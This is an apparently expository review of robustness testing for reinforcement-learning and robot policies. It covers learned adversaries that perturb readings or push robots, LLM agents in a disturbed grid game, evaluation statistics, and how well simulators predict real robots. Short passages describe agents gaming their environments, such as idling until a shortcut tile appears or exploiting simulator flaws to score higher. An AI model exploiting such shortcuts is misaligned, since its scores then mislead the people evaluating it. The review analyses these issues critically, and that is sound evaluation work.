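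The scores under attack are the lowest the researchers found across several adversary settings. They are upper limits on the worst-case score, because a better search might find a more damaging attack. A policy may therefore survive a learned adversary only because that adversary was weak.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two causes of such failures. A neural network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered reading, or the policy itself may be fragile even when it processes its readings perfectly. To isolate the second cause, they calculated an exact policy for a small grid world without using a neural network. The agent easily reached its target when undisturbed, but it repeatedly ran into a trap when the adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell.

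They then fixed that adversary and computed a policy with a memory of eight internal states, which nearly eliminated the damage. The result covers only that adversary, though, and a new one trained against this policy might still defeat it.

### Training against an opponent

If a new adversary can exploit a policy that has adapted to the old one, a natural response is to keep training both. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) did this with an adversary that applies physical forces. They reasoned that many differences between a simulator and reality act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a push at the feet against the direction of motion.

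The opponent's strength and the places where it can push are fixed in advance. On Hopper it pushes the foot, and on HalfCheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. The two players receive opposite rewards and take turns to learn:

1. The robot's policy trains for several rounds while the opponent's policy stays the same.
2. The opponent trains against the updated robot.
3. The cycle repeats.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for the best policies trained without an opponent. On Hopper and Swimmer, the best RARL policy scored slightly lower than the best ordinary one. RARL policies performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, even though the opponent in training could only apply forces.

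When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the opponent pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. A push in the other direction would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

In their paper on learned adversaries, Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which applies the same scheme to false readings instead of forces. A fixed adversary that distorts readings makes the problem partially observable for the agent, so they also gave some of their agents memory. Memory alone doesn't explain ATLA's resistance to false readings. On Ant, under the strongest attack, a policy with memory scored −513 when trained without an adversary and 716 when trained with one.

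An adversary can also be another agent in the victim's environment, such as a rival player. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Gleave and colleagues in which the adversary learns actions that change the environment, and therefore what the victim observes, without editing the observations directly.

Later work has found RARL difficult to train. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that RARL can be unstable even in linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control theory. A policy can also improve its average performance against an adversary and still fail badly on rare occasions. The paper notes a criticism that RARL cannot avoid such catastrophic events because it does not model risk explicitly.

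According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the opponent may also learn faster than the robot and push so hard that training becomes unstable. The paper proposes scoring the opponent by the cost it causes divided by the squared size of its pushes. Suppose hard pushes cause a cost of 100 with a total squared size of 50, while gentle, well-timed ones cause a cost of 30 with a total of 5. An opponent scored on cost alone would choose the hard pushes, but under the ratio the gentle ones score 6 and the hard ones 2. The ratio therefore rewards the opponent for finding weaknesses rather than using brute force.

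### A language model as the adversary

Gu and colleagues used a large language model as an adversary that needs no training of its own. They gave it the Ant robot's current readings, current reward and previous reward, and asked it to revise the readings slightly if the reward had risen. A PPO policy then received the revised readings. In one version, they asked the model for noise between 0.2 and 0.8 and compared this with uniform random noise over the same range.

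PPO's reward fell further with the language model than with uniform noise, and further when the language model intervened every 100 steps than every 500. In a run of 1,000 steps, that means about ten altered observations compared with two. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

The two disturbances in this comparison may not have been equally large. In the code on Robust-Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor* page, uniform noise adds the same random number to every reading, while the language model rewrites each reading separately. The prompt gives the model a range, but the code does not clip answers that fall outside it. If the experiment used similar code, the model could have changed a reading by far more than 0.8.

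A language model that stayed within the range of 0.2 to 0.8 could still have produced larger errors than uniform noise. Numbers drawn uniformly from that range have a root mean square of 0.53, so adding 0.8 to every reading would make errors 1.5 times as large. Uniform noise over this range also shifts the readings upward, as the noise in the CartPole wrapper does.

A fairer control would reuse the language model's own errors. The tester could record each set of errors and apply it at a random later moment, when the robot is in a different position. The errors would be the same size but unrelated to the robot's current situation. If the reward fell just as far, the language model's choice of errors for each situation would not have mattered.

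The experiment also does not measure a worst case, because the language model acts only at fixed intervals and is not instructed to find the most damaging reading. In contrast, the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues acts at every step and improves by observing how much reward the agent loses.

### Could the worst case happen?

The falls that Uesato and colleagues found could all happen in ordinary use, because every starting pose came from the ordinary distribution. Their weighting also estimates how often such falls would happen, which testing with an adversary that alters every reading does not. Each error the adversary adds may be within the sensor's tolerance, but ordinary noise is very unlikely to produce 111 coordinated errors at one step and again at the next.

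Someone with access to the sensor data could deliberately produce disturbances chosen to make the policy fail. Some natural faults fall between these disturbances and independent random noise. For instance, a badly calibrated sensor gives an error that persists in one direction, which such noise almost never does. Good performance against a strong learned adversary is evidence that the policy can cope with natural faults of this kind within the limit set for the adversary, but poor performance doesn't show that the policy will fail in use.

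Guarding against the worst case can lower an agent's score under random noise. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO scored 3,619 under random noise, compared with 5,486 for standard PPO. Under the learned adversary, SA-PPO scored 3,028 and standard PPO scored −660. If every episode contained one of these two disturbances, SA-PPO would have the higher average only if the adversary appeared in more than about a third of episodes. If a single bad episode would wreck the robot, SA-PPO might still be the better choice even if the adversary appeared much less often.

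The limit on the adversary is therefore an important part of the result. Pinto and colleagues point out that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from succeeding. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that earlier methods assume someone has already tuned the set of disturbances so that a policy prepared for the worst of them also does best in deployment. Its method aims to produce a robust policy even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

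### A key that stops working

Conditions can also change partway through an episode, so that a plan that was working stops working. Aryan, Liu and Childress (2025), in *AbideGym*, describe a wrapper that does this to a small MiniGrid task. The agent normally picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The wrapper counts the steps since the agent last moved and responds in stages:

1. At half the time limit, a warning phase begins.
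2. Past the limit, the key stops working and a coloured trigger tile appears. Stepping on the tile now unlocks the door.
3. If the agent stays idle past a second limit, the grid grows, for example from 4 by 4 to 6 by 6. New walls may appear, and the agent returns to its starting position.

Aryan and colleagues present a design rather than test results. They illustrate an agent that learns to use the key, then the tile, then whichever is more convenient, but they call this progression idealised. One experiment they propose is to train an agent on the ordinary task, move it to the changing one, and check whether it learns to use the tile without forgetting how to use the key.

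The trigger also needs testing. Aryan and colleagues want it to catch agents that are stuck in a loop, but an agent that moves back and forth between two cells keeps resetting the counter. A slow but careful agent that pauses before each move may also set off the change.

### When the agent sets off its own disturbance

A disturbance that depends on the agent's behaviour makes scores hard to compare. Suppose one agent never pauses and succeeds in 90% of episodes, while another pauses often and succeeds in 60%. The first agent may never have faced a broken key, in which case its score is no evidence of how it would adapt. The second faced a harder task and may be more adaptable.

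An agent could also benefit from the disturbance. Suppose that fetching the key and reaching the door takes 12 steps, but the trigger tile appears after 6 idle steps and is only 3 steps away. Waiting for the tile opens the door after 9 steps. An agent trained in this environment could learn to stand still until the tile appears, and its higher score would reflect this shortcut rather than an ability to recover from surprises.

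A tester can separate these effects by breaking the key at the same step for every agent, whether or not the agent has been idle. But agents may have reached different places by then, and a broken key doesn't affect an agent that has already opened the door. For a closer comparison, the tester can save a simulator state in which the agent is holding the key in front of the locked door, break the key, and start every agent from that state. Agents with memory would also need the same history of observations. The original behaviour-triggered test is still useful for measuring overall performance if the report includes how often each agent triggered the change.

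Learned adversaries raise a similar problem, since each policy faces an opponent trained specifically against it. Giving every opponent the same limit makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the opponents must also search equally thoroughly for ways to cause failure. Otherwise, one policy may appear more robust only because its opponent trained for less time.

### The Grid Game

A fixed schedule is the simplest alternative to a behavioural trigger. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses one in a text game for language models. The player must collect three keys and leave through a door within a limit such as 200 steps. It sees only the 5 by 5 area around it, and up to 20% of the visible cells may be misread. Scanning a wider area uses energy.

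Some tiles follow a hidden rule that the player has to discover by experiment. When the player uses one of these tiles, it has a 50% chance of becoming a key if the player's energy is high. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. In all other cases it becomes empty floor.

Conditions also change during the game. Every 25 steps, the "weather" may alter how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the player jumps to a fixed landing tile. Every 100 steps, the player's abilities change, so moves may fail more often or scanning may use more energy. The prompt includes a warning that the world can change, and the log may include a notice when it does, so the game tests how well a model responds to a change more than whether it notices one.

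Five models played 50 games on each board size with all the disturbances active. The table gives the share of games won and, in brackets, the average number of steps in those wins.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
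| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 clearly did worst. It spent much of its early energy using tiles and rarely scanned. The order of the other four is less certain. On the largest board, Gemini 3 Pro won six more games than GPT-5.2, a gap of 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with board size, but much of that change could be due to chance.

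They also interpret short wins and high scores as signs that some models inferred unstated goals. In the games they won on the largest board, GPT-5 mini averaged a score of −2.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged −28.3. These averages leave out lost games, so each model's figure comes from a different set of games, and a model that wins only the easy ones will look efficient.

The fixed schedule also exposes different models to different changes. A typical 23-step win by GPT-5 mini on the smallest board ended before the first shift, while an 85-step win by GPT-5.2 on the largest included three shifts and a jump. The player's own abilities change at step 100, after a typical win by any of the four stronger models. This change may have contributed to some losses, but the game as scheduled is a poor test of how well the models adapt to it.

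These results also can't show how many wins the disturbances prevented, because the main comparison has no undisturbed games. Some losses may have been unavoidable. The generator places two keys and the player needs three, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. If a board has only two rule tiles and no hidden cell turns into a key, even a perfect player will fail to find a third key in a quarter of games.

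In separate tests, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka introduced one disturbance at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped every 10 steps, and moderate observation noise seemed to help both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers suggest that disruption can aid exploration. But each setting had only five games, so one extra win raises the win rate by 20 percentage points. A model that wins half its games has about a 3% chance of winning all five. With four models and many settings, a few perfect results are likely to occur by chance.

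## Whether the results repeat and predict behaviour on real robots

Five games per setting are too few, but even thousands of episodes can give misleading results if they all come from one trained policy. Running the same training code with a different random seed produces a different policy, which may perform much better or worse under the same disturbance.

### Training runs and test episodes

An algorithm's average score varies because training runs differ and because each policy meets easier and harder episodes. With k training runs and n test episodes per run, the variance of the average is

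σ²(runs)/k + σ²(episodes)/(kn)

Suppose the standard deviation of the score is 10 points between training runs and 30 points between episodes of the same policy. Five runs with 20 episodes each give an average with a standard error of 5.4. Increasing the test to 2,000 episodes per run lowers the error only to 4.5, because the variation between the five policies remains. Ten runs with 10 episodes each give a slightly lower error of 4.4.

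Large samples are hard to collect on real robots, so the interval matters even more there. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 20 real-robot trials per condition with 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for success rates. For 10 successes in 20 trials, that interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

### An interval for retention

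Retention is a ratio, so noise in either score affects it. If N is the mean nominal score, r is the retention, and σ_N and σ_P are the standard deviations of the nominal and perturbed scores, the standard error of r over n episodes per condition is roughly

√(σ_P² + r²σ_N² − 2rρσ_Pσ_N) / (N√n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores. It is zero if the tester draws the nominal and perturbed episodes independently. If each perturbed episode starts from the same state and seed as a nominal one, ρ is usually positive, because a hard start lowers both scores.

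For example, a policy that averages 80 in the nominal environment and 60 under perturbation has a retention of 0.75. If the standard deviation is 20 in each condition, 20 separate episodes per condition give a standard error of 0.07 for the retention. Pairing the episodes lowers it to 0.034 if the correlation ρ between pairs is 0.8. Reaching the same standard error without pairing would take about 86 episodes per condition.

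This error describes only one policy. To compare two algorithms, the tester needs the retention of several training runs of each. The following values are made up:

| Algorithm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The variance between runs is 0.008 for A and 0.005 for B, so with five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.008/5 + 0.005/5), or 0.051. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors in each direction. The difference of 0.10 therefore has an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, which is compatible with no advantage for A. Twenty runs of each algorithm, with the same means and spread, would narrow the interval to 0.05–0.15.

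Subtracting B from A run by run would also give a narrower interval, from 0.04 to 0.16, but this is valid only if the matched runs have something in common, such as starting from the same partly trained network. Using the same seed number for two otherwise unrelated runs is not enough.

### Following performance after a shift

Losses can also occur at different times without changing the average. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, give the example of three imaginary agents in steadily worsening conditions. All three have an average return of 10, but one agent's return holds steady while another's starts highest and ends lowest.

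The method runs two copies of a trained agent with the same seeds in a deterministic simulator, so they behave identically until the experimenter disturbs one of them halfway through. The other copy is the control. The effect is the change in the disturbed copy's average minus the change in the control's. If both average 20 before the disturbance, and afterwards the control still averages 20 but the disturbed copy averages 12, the effect is −8 per episode, or a cumulative −400 over 50 episodes.

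Fujimoto and colleagues applied this to published A2C and PPO agents for Atari games, altering the screen images to mislead the agents' networks. Under constant attack, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. When the attacks occurred at random times, PPO's forecast returns were higher than A2C's, although the 99% prediction intervals overlapped in most games.

Part of this reversal may come from how the method scores robustness. It ranks agents by the total points they lose, and PPO had more points to lose because it outscored A2C in every undisturbed game. An agent that drops from 20 to 10 loses more points than one that drops from 6 to 0, even though it keeps half its score and the other keeps none. The team used ten random seeds, but only to vary the tests of agents that were already trained. The comparison is therefore better evidence about those particular agents than about the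 two algorithms.

The team also studied five PPO agents that jointly controlled a simulated power system. Replacing one or two with agents from another trained group made little difference, but replacing three sharply reduced performance. Swapping in a single untrained agent reduced performance even more.

Tracking returns over time is most useful when conditions keep changing or the agent keeps learning. A frozen policy that carries no memory between episodes should not get steadily worse under a constant disturbance, so an apparent trend is probably noise. The control run also requires a simulator that repeats exactly, and Fujimoto and colleagues say their method does not cover simulators that don't.

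### The same checkpoint, run again

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that this condition may fail in practice. They tested the policy that won a 2025 competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household chores. The competition had 50 tasks with ten variations each, and scored the robot by the share of a task's sub-goals it completed.

The researchers ran the published checkpoint of the trained network with the published seeds and the official installation script. Their scores differed noticeably from the posted ones on most tasks, by more than 27% on three of them. On another task, they measured 0.1 where the official score was zero.

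They suspect the simulator is not deterministic and that small differences in lighting or shadows between runs changed the policy's behaviour, but they did not isolate this cause. Running the checkpoint twice on one machine, and then on a second machine, would help separate randomness in the simulator from differences in hardware or software.

Small differences in the images could produce large gaps in a task's score by changing the outcomes of a few close trials. In the posted results, the policy often either completed a task or failed it entirely, depending on the variation. If each trial were a coin toss between full credit and none, the average scores of two independent sets of ten trials would differ by at least 0.3 about a quarter of the time. The average over all 50 tasks should be much more stable than the score on any one task.

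This kind of variation also affects action agreement. If two nominal runs with the same seed select the same action only 72% of the time, an agreement of 70% under perturbation is little evidence that the perturbation changed anything. A tester using such a simulator should therefore compare two nominal runs first.

### Detecting a disturbance without the reward

Like the success rate in the drawer test, the BEHAVIOR-1K score does not count damage. In one of Rasouli and colleagues' examples, a robot completes three of four sub-goals and scores 0.75 despite dropping an appliance. Their safety-aware score gives no credit for the dropped appliance, which lowers the score to 0.5.

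Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, look for disturbances in the flow of observations and actions instead. Their measure, bipredictability, is

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is the observation, A is the action and S′ is the next observation. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′.

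If S and A are independent coin flips and S′ records both results, S′ has 2 bits of entropy and P = 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5, the highest possible value. If the agent instead copies the observation as its action and S′ records the result, all three variables contain the same bit, and P = 1/3. An action that depends on the observation adds less new information, so P stays below 0.5.

The team trained 21 agents on HalfCheetah, 11 with SAC and 10 with PPO, and froze the policies. Each agent faced eight disturbances, one per trial, for a total of 168 trials. The disturbances were three levels of action noise, two of observation noise, two of outside force and one of stronger gravity. Each trial lasted 50 episodes, and the disturbance began at episode 15.

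The monitor calculated P and three related quantities over windows of 300 steps, starting a new window every 50 steps. The 14 undisturbed episodes provided a mean and standard deviation for each quantity. A trial counted as detected if any of the four quantities later moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. The researchers applied the same threshold to the reward.

| Signal | Trials detected | Median delay, in windows |
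|---|---|---|
| Any of the four quantities | 89.3% | 42 |
| P alone | 73.2% | 74 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

The comparison between 89.3% and 44.0% favours the monitor, which has four chances to raise an alarm while the reward has only one. Comparing P alone with the reward is fairer, and P still detected more disturbances.

More seriously, the researchers ran no separate undisturbed trials to count false alarms, as they acknowledge. The 36 episodes after the disturbance began contain about 120 non-overlapping windows. If readings in undisturbed windows were independent and normally distributed, a single signal would cross the threshold at least once in 28% of undisturbed trials of that length, and at least one of four independent signals would cross it in 73%. The monitor's four signals are related, so its false-alarm rate would probably be lower than 73%, but some of the reported detections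 may well be false alarms.

The baseline value of P also needs checking. It averaged 0.33 across the agents, which Hafez and colleagues attribute to responsive behaviour, but a short window can produce the same number. If no combination of readings occurs twice in 300 steps, every entropy in the formula equals log₂ 300, and P is exactly 1/3 whatever the agent does. Sorting each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings into three bins allows 129 million combinations, although the researchers grouped the readings by body part to make repeats more common. Their other measurements rule out the case in which nothing repeats, but having few repeats could still have affected P. Running the same calculation on an agent that acts at random would help show whether it did.

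A true detection can occur even when the policy is working, because the monitor reads the same noisy observations as the agent and can respond to noise that the agent handles well. If the reward stays steady in such a trial, the policy may be robust to that noise. The method could still be useful as an early warning, but the evidence so far comes from a single simulated robot.

### Do simulators rank policies as robots do?

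Repeatable results from a simulator may still fail to predict how a real robot behaves. The most direct check is to run the same policies in a simulator and on a robot, as Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They used SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that imitate two common laboratory set-ups. The policies were trained on recordings of real robots, so the simulator was used only for testing.

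To bring the simulated scenes closer to the real ones, the researchers did three things:

1. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the real path.
2. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects.
3. They copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

They then compared the simulated and real success rates using two measures. Pearson's correlation r is 1 if the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate to any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps over all policies.

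Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of real trials. If the simulator reverses the order of the lower two, MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 0.03. If it reverses the order of the upper two, MMRV is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0)/3, or 0.20. Spearman's correlation ρ is 0.5 in both cases because it compares only the rankings.

For six policies on the Google Robot tasks, r averaged 0.924 and MMRV 0.056. Prediction error on held-out recordings, a common way to choose between such policies, had an r of only 0.308. But one of the six was a network from the beginning of training, and policies that differ so widely are easier to rank than similar ones. *AutoEval* (2025) later found that SIMPLER matched the real robot on some tasks but not others. For example, Open-π0 did very badly at putting a simulated eggplant in a sink but usually succeeded with a real one.

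*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) makes a harder comparison. It tests five recent vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change, using three simulators and a real robot. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the simulated and real rankings.

| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
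| Layout of objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

No simulator is best for every type of change. VLA-Arena exactly reproduced the real ranking when the wording changed, but when the appearance changed, its ranking was unrelated to the real one. With only five policies, a random order reaches a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so most of these values are weak evidence on their own.

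The ranking of policies on the real robot is uncertain too. For each kind of change, each policy had 5 real trials per task, or 45 over the nine tasks. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Some disagreements between the simulated and real rankings may therefore come from chance in the real trials rather than a fault in the simulator.

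*H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so it calculates the correlation over all 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling makes the estimate steadier, but the correlation then also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. If every method succeeds about 80% of the time on one task and 20% on another, both in simulation and on the robot, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within each task. The benchmark also reports MMRV within tasks, which would reveal that problem.

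### Do they show the same weaknesses?

A robustness test should also show which disturbances lower success most. Li and colleagues changed the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and surrounding objects for two policies, both in SIMPLER and on the real robot. In both settings, camera position and table texture had large effects, while lighting and extra objects had small ones. New solid table colours lowered success by 2% in simulation and 4% on the real robot, while new patterns lowered it by 24% in simulation and 25% on the real robot.

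The researchers also used the simulator to predict how a change in the robot arm's appearance would affect policies on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one realistic arm colour and in none with the simulator's original arm texture. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the simulator than agreement on conditions already tested, although it covers only one kind of change and one task.

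The 2026 comparison of three simulators scores each kind of change from 0 (least damaging) to 1 (most damaging) for each policy, then averages the scores over the policies.

| Setting | Appearance | Wording | Layout | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

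REALM ranks the four changes in the same order as tests on the real robot. A developer relying on VLA-Arena would have concentrated on layout, although unfamiliar objects caused the largest losses on the real robot.

These scores compare the changes only with each other, so they don't show whether a simulator's disturbances are too mild overall. If success drops from 90% to 88% in a simulator and from 90% to 20% on a robot, both drops can receive a score of 1. Measurements from real machines, such as the delays and noise levels that Chen and colleagues took from robot logs, help with this problem.

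Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised the average ρ from 0.70 to 0.88. The training probably removes failures caused only by the simulator's unfamiliar appearance. But the simulated test then measures an adapted policy instead of the one that runs on the robot. The researchers also warn that too much of this training hides how well a policy generalises.

### How far near-perfect scores fall

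Simulated tests can still expose weaknesses that an ordinary benchmark misses. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of each scene in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested ten policies. Success rates for six of them appear below, in percent.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
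|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |

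The original score does not reliably predict how well a model performs when the camera is moved. UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, while π0-fast started almost 10 points lower and fell only to 66.4%. Some of the changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing around the scene by as much as 75 degrees.

Policies lost little performance when instructions were reworded, but they looked stable because they ignored the instructions. When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, policies still tended to reach for the soup, and success fell almost to zero.

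Combined disturbances reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. The researchers tested the model with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials per condition, and calculated an interaction score for each pair. The scores were consistently negative. A score is negative exactly when retention under both changes is lower than the product of the two separate retentions. For example, if two changes each leave a retention of 0.8, the score is negative when the combination leaves less than 0.64.

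The final benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often four reference policies succeeded, not by the physical size of the change. Any fall in success rate from level 1 to level 5 is therefore partly a result of the sorting, at least for those four policies.

Further training on more than 20,000 recordings from varied scenes raised the overall success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The benchmark was an easier test for the further-trained policy because its training had included the same kinds of change.

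Newer policies do better, but unevenly. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one checkpoint scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without extra training, 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall, but only 60.9% when the camera moved and 58.4% when the layout changed. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 scored 84.6% overall, while the paper's own policy fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

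### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Nearly all the policies in these robot comparisons learned by imitation, that is, by reproducing the actions in recorded demonstrations. These include the RT-1 and Octo policies in SIMPLER and nine of the ten policies in LIBERO-Plus. The exception is RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to an imitation-trained policy.

The most direct evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning comes from comparing RIPT-VLA with OpenVLA-OFT, a similar policy trained only by imitation. Their original success rates were 97.5% for RIPT-VLA and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. Of the seven kinds of change tested, RIPT-VLA did better only on lighting, and all the differences were below 3 percentage points. On the full benchmark, RIPT-VLA scored 68.4%, or 0.70 of its original success rate, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6%, or 0.72 of its original rate.

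Reinforcement learning therefore brought no visible gain in robustness. That is unsurprising if the extra training used ordinary LIBERO scenes, where the policy already succeeded almost every time. The result does not show what reinforcement learning in scenes with moved cameras and changed starting poses would achieve. The comparison also covers only two policies, so the difference of 1.2 points could come from variation between training runs.

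The agreement between simulators and robots may not hold for agents trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator that later tests them. Li and colleagues cite Kadian and colleagues, who noted that navigation policies trained in simulation may exploit the simulator's imperfections. An agent rewarded over millions of simulated steps can learn to do this, unlike a policy trained by imitation only on real recordings, and may then score higher in the simulator than on a robot, even under perturbation.
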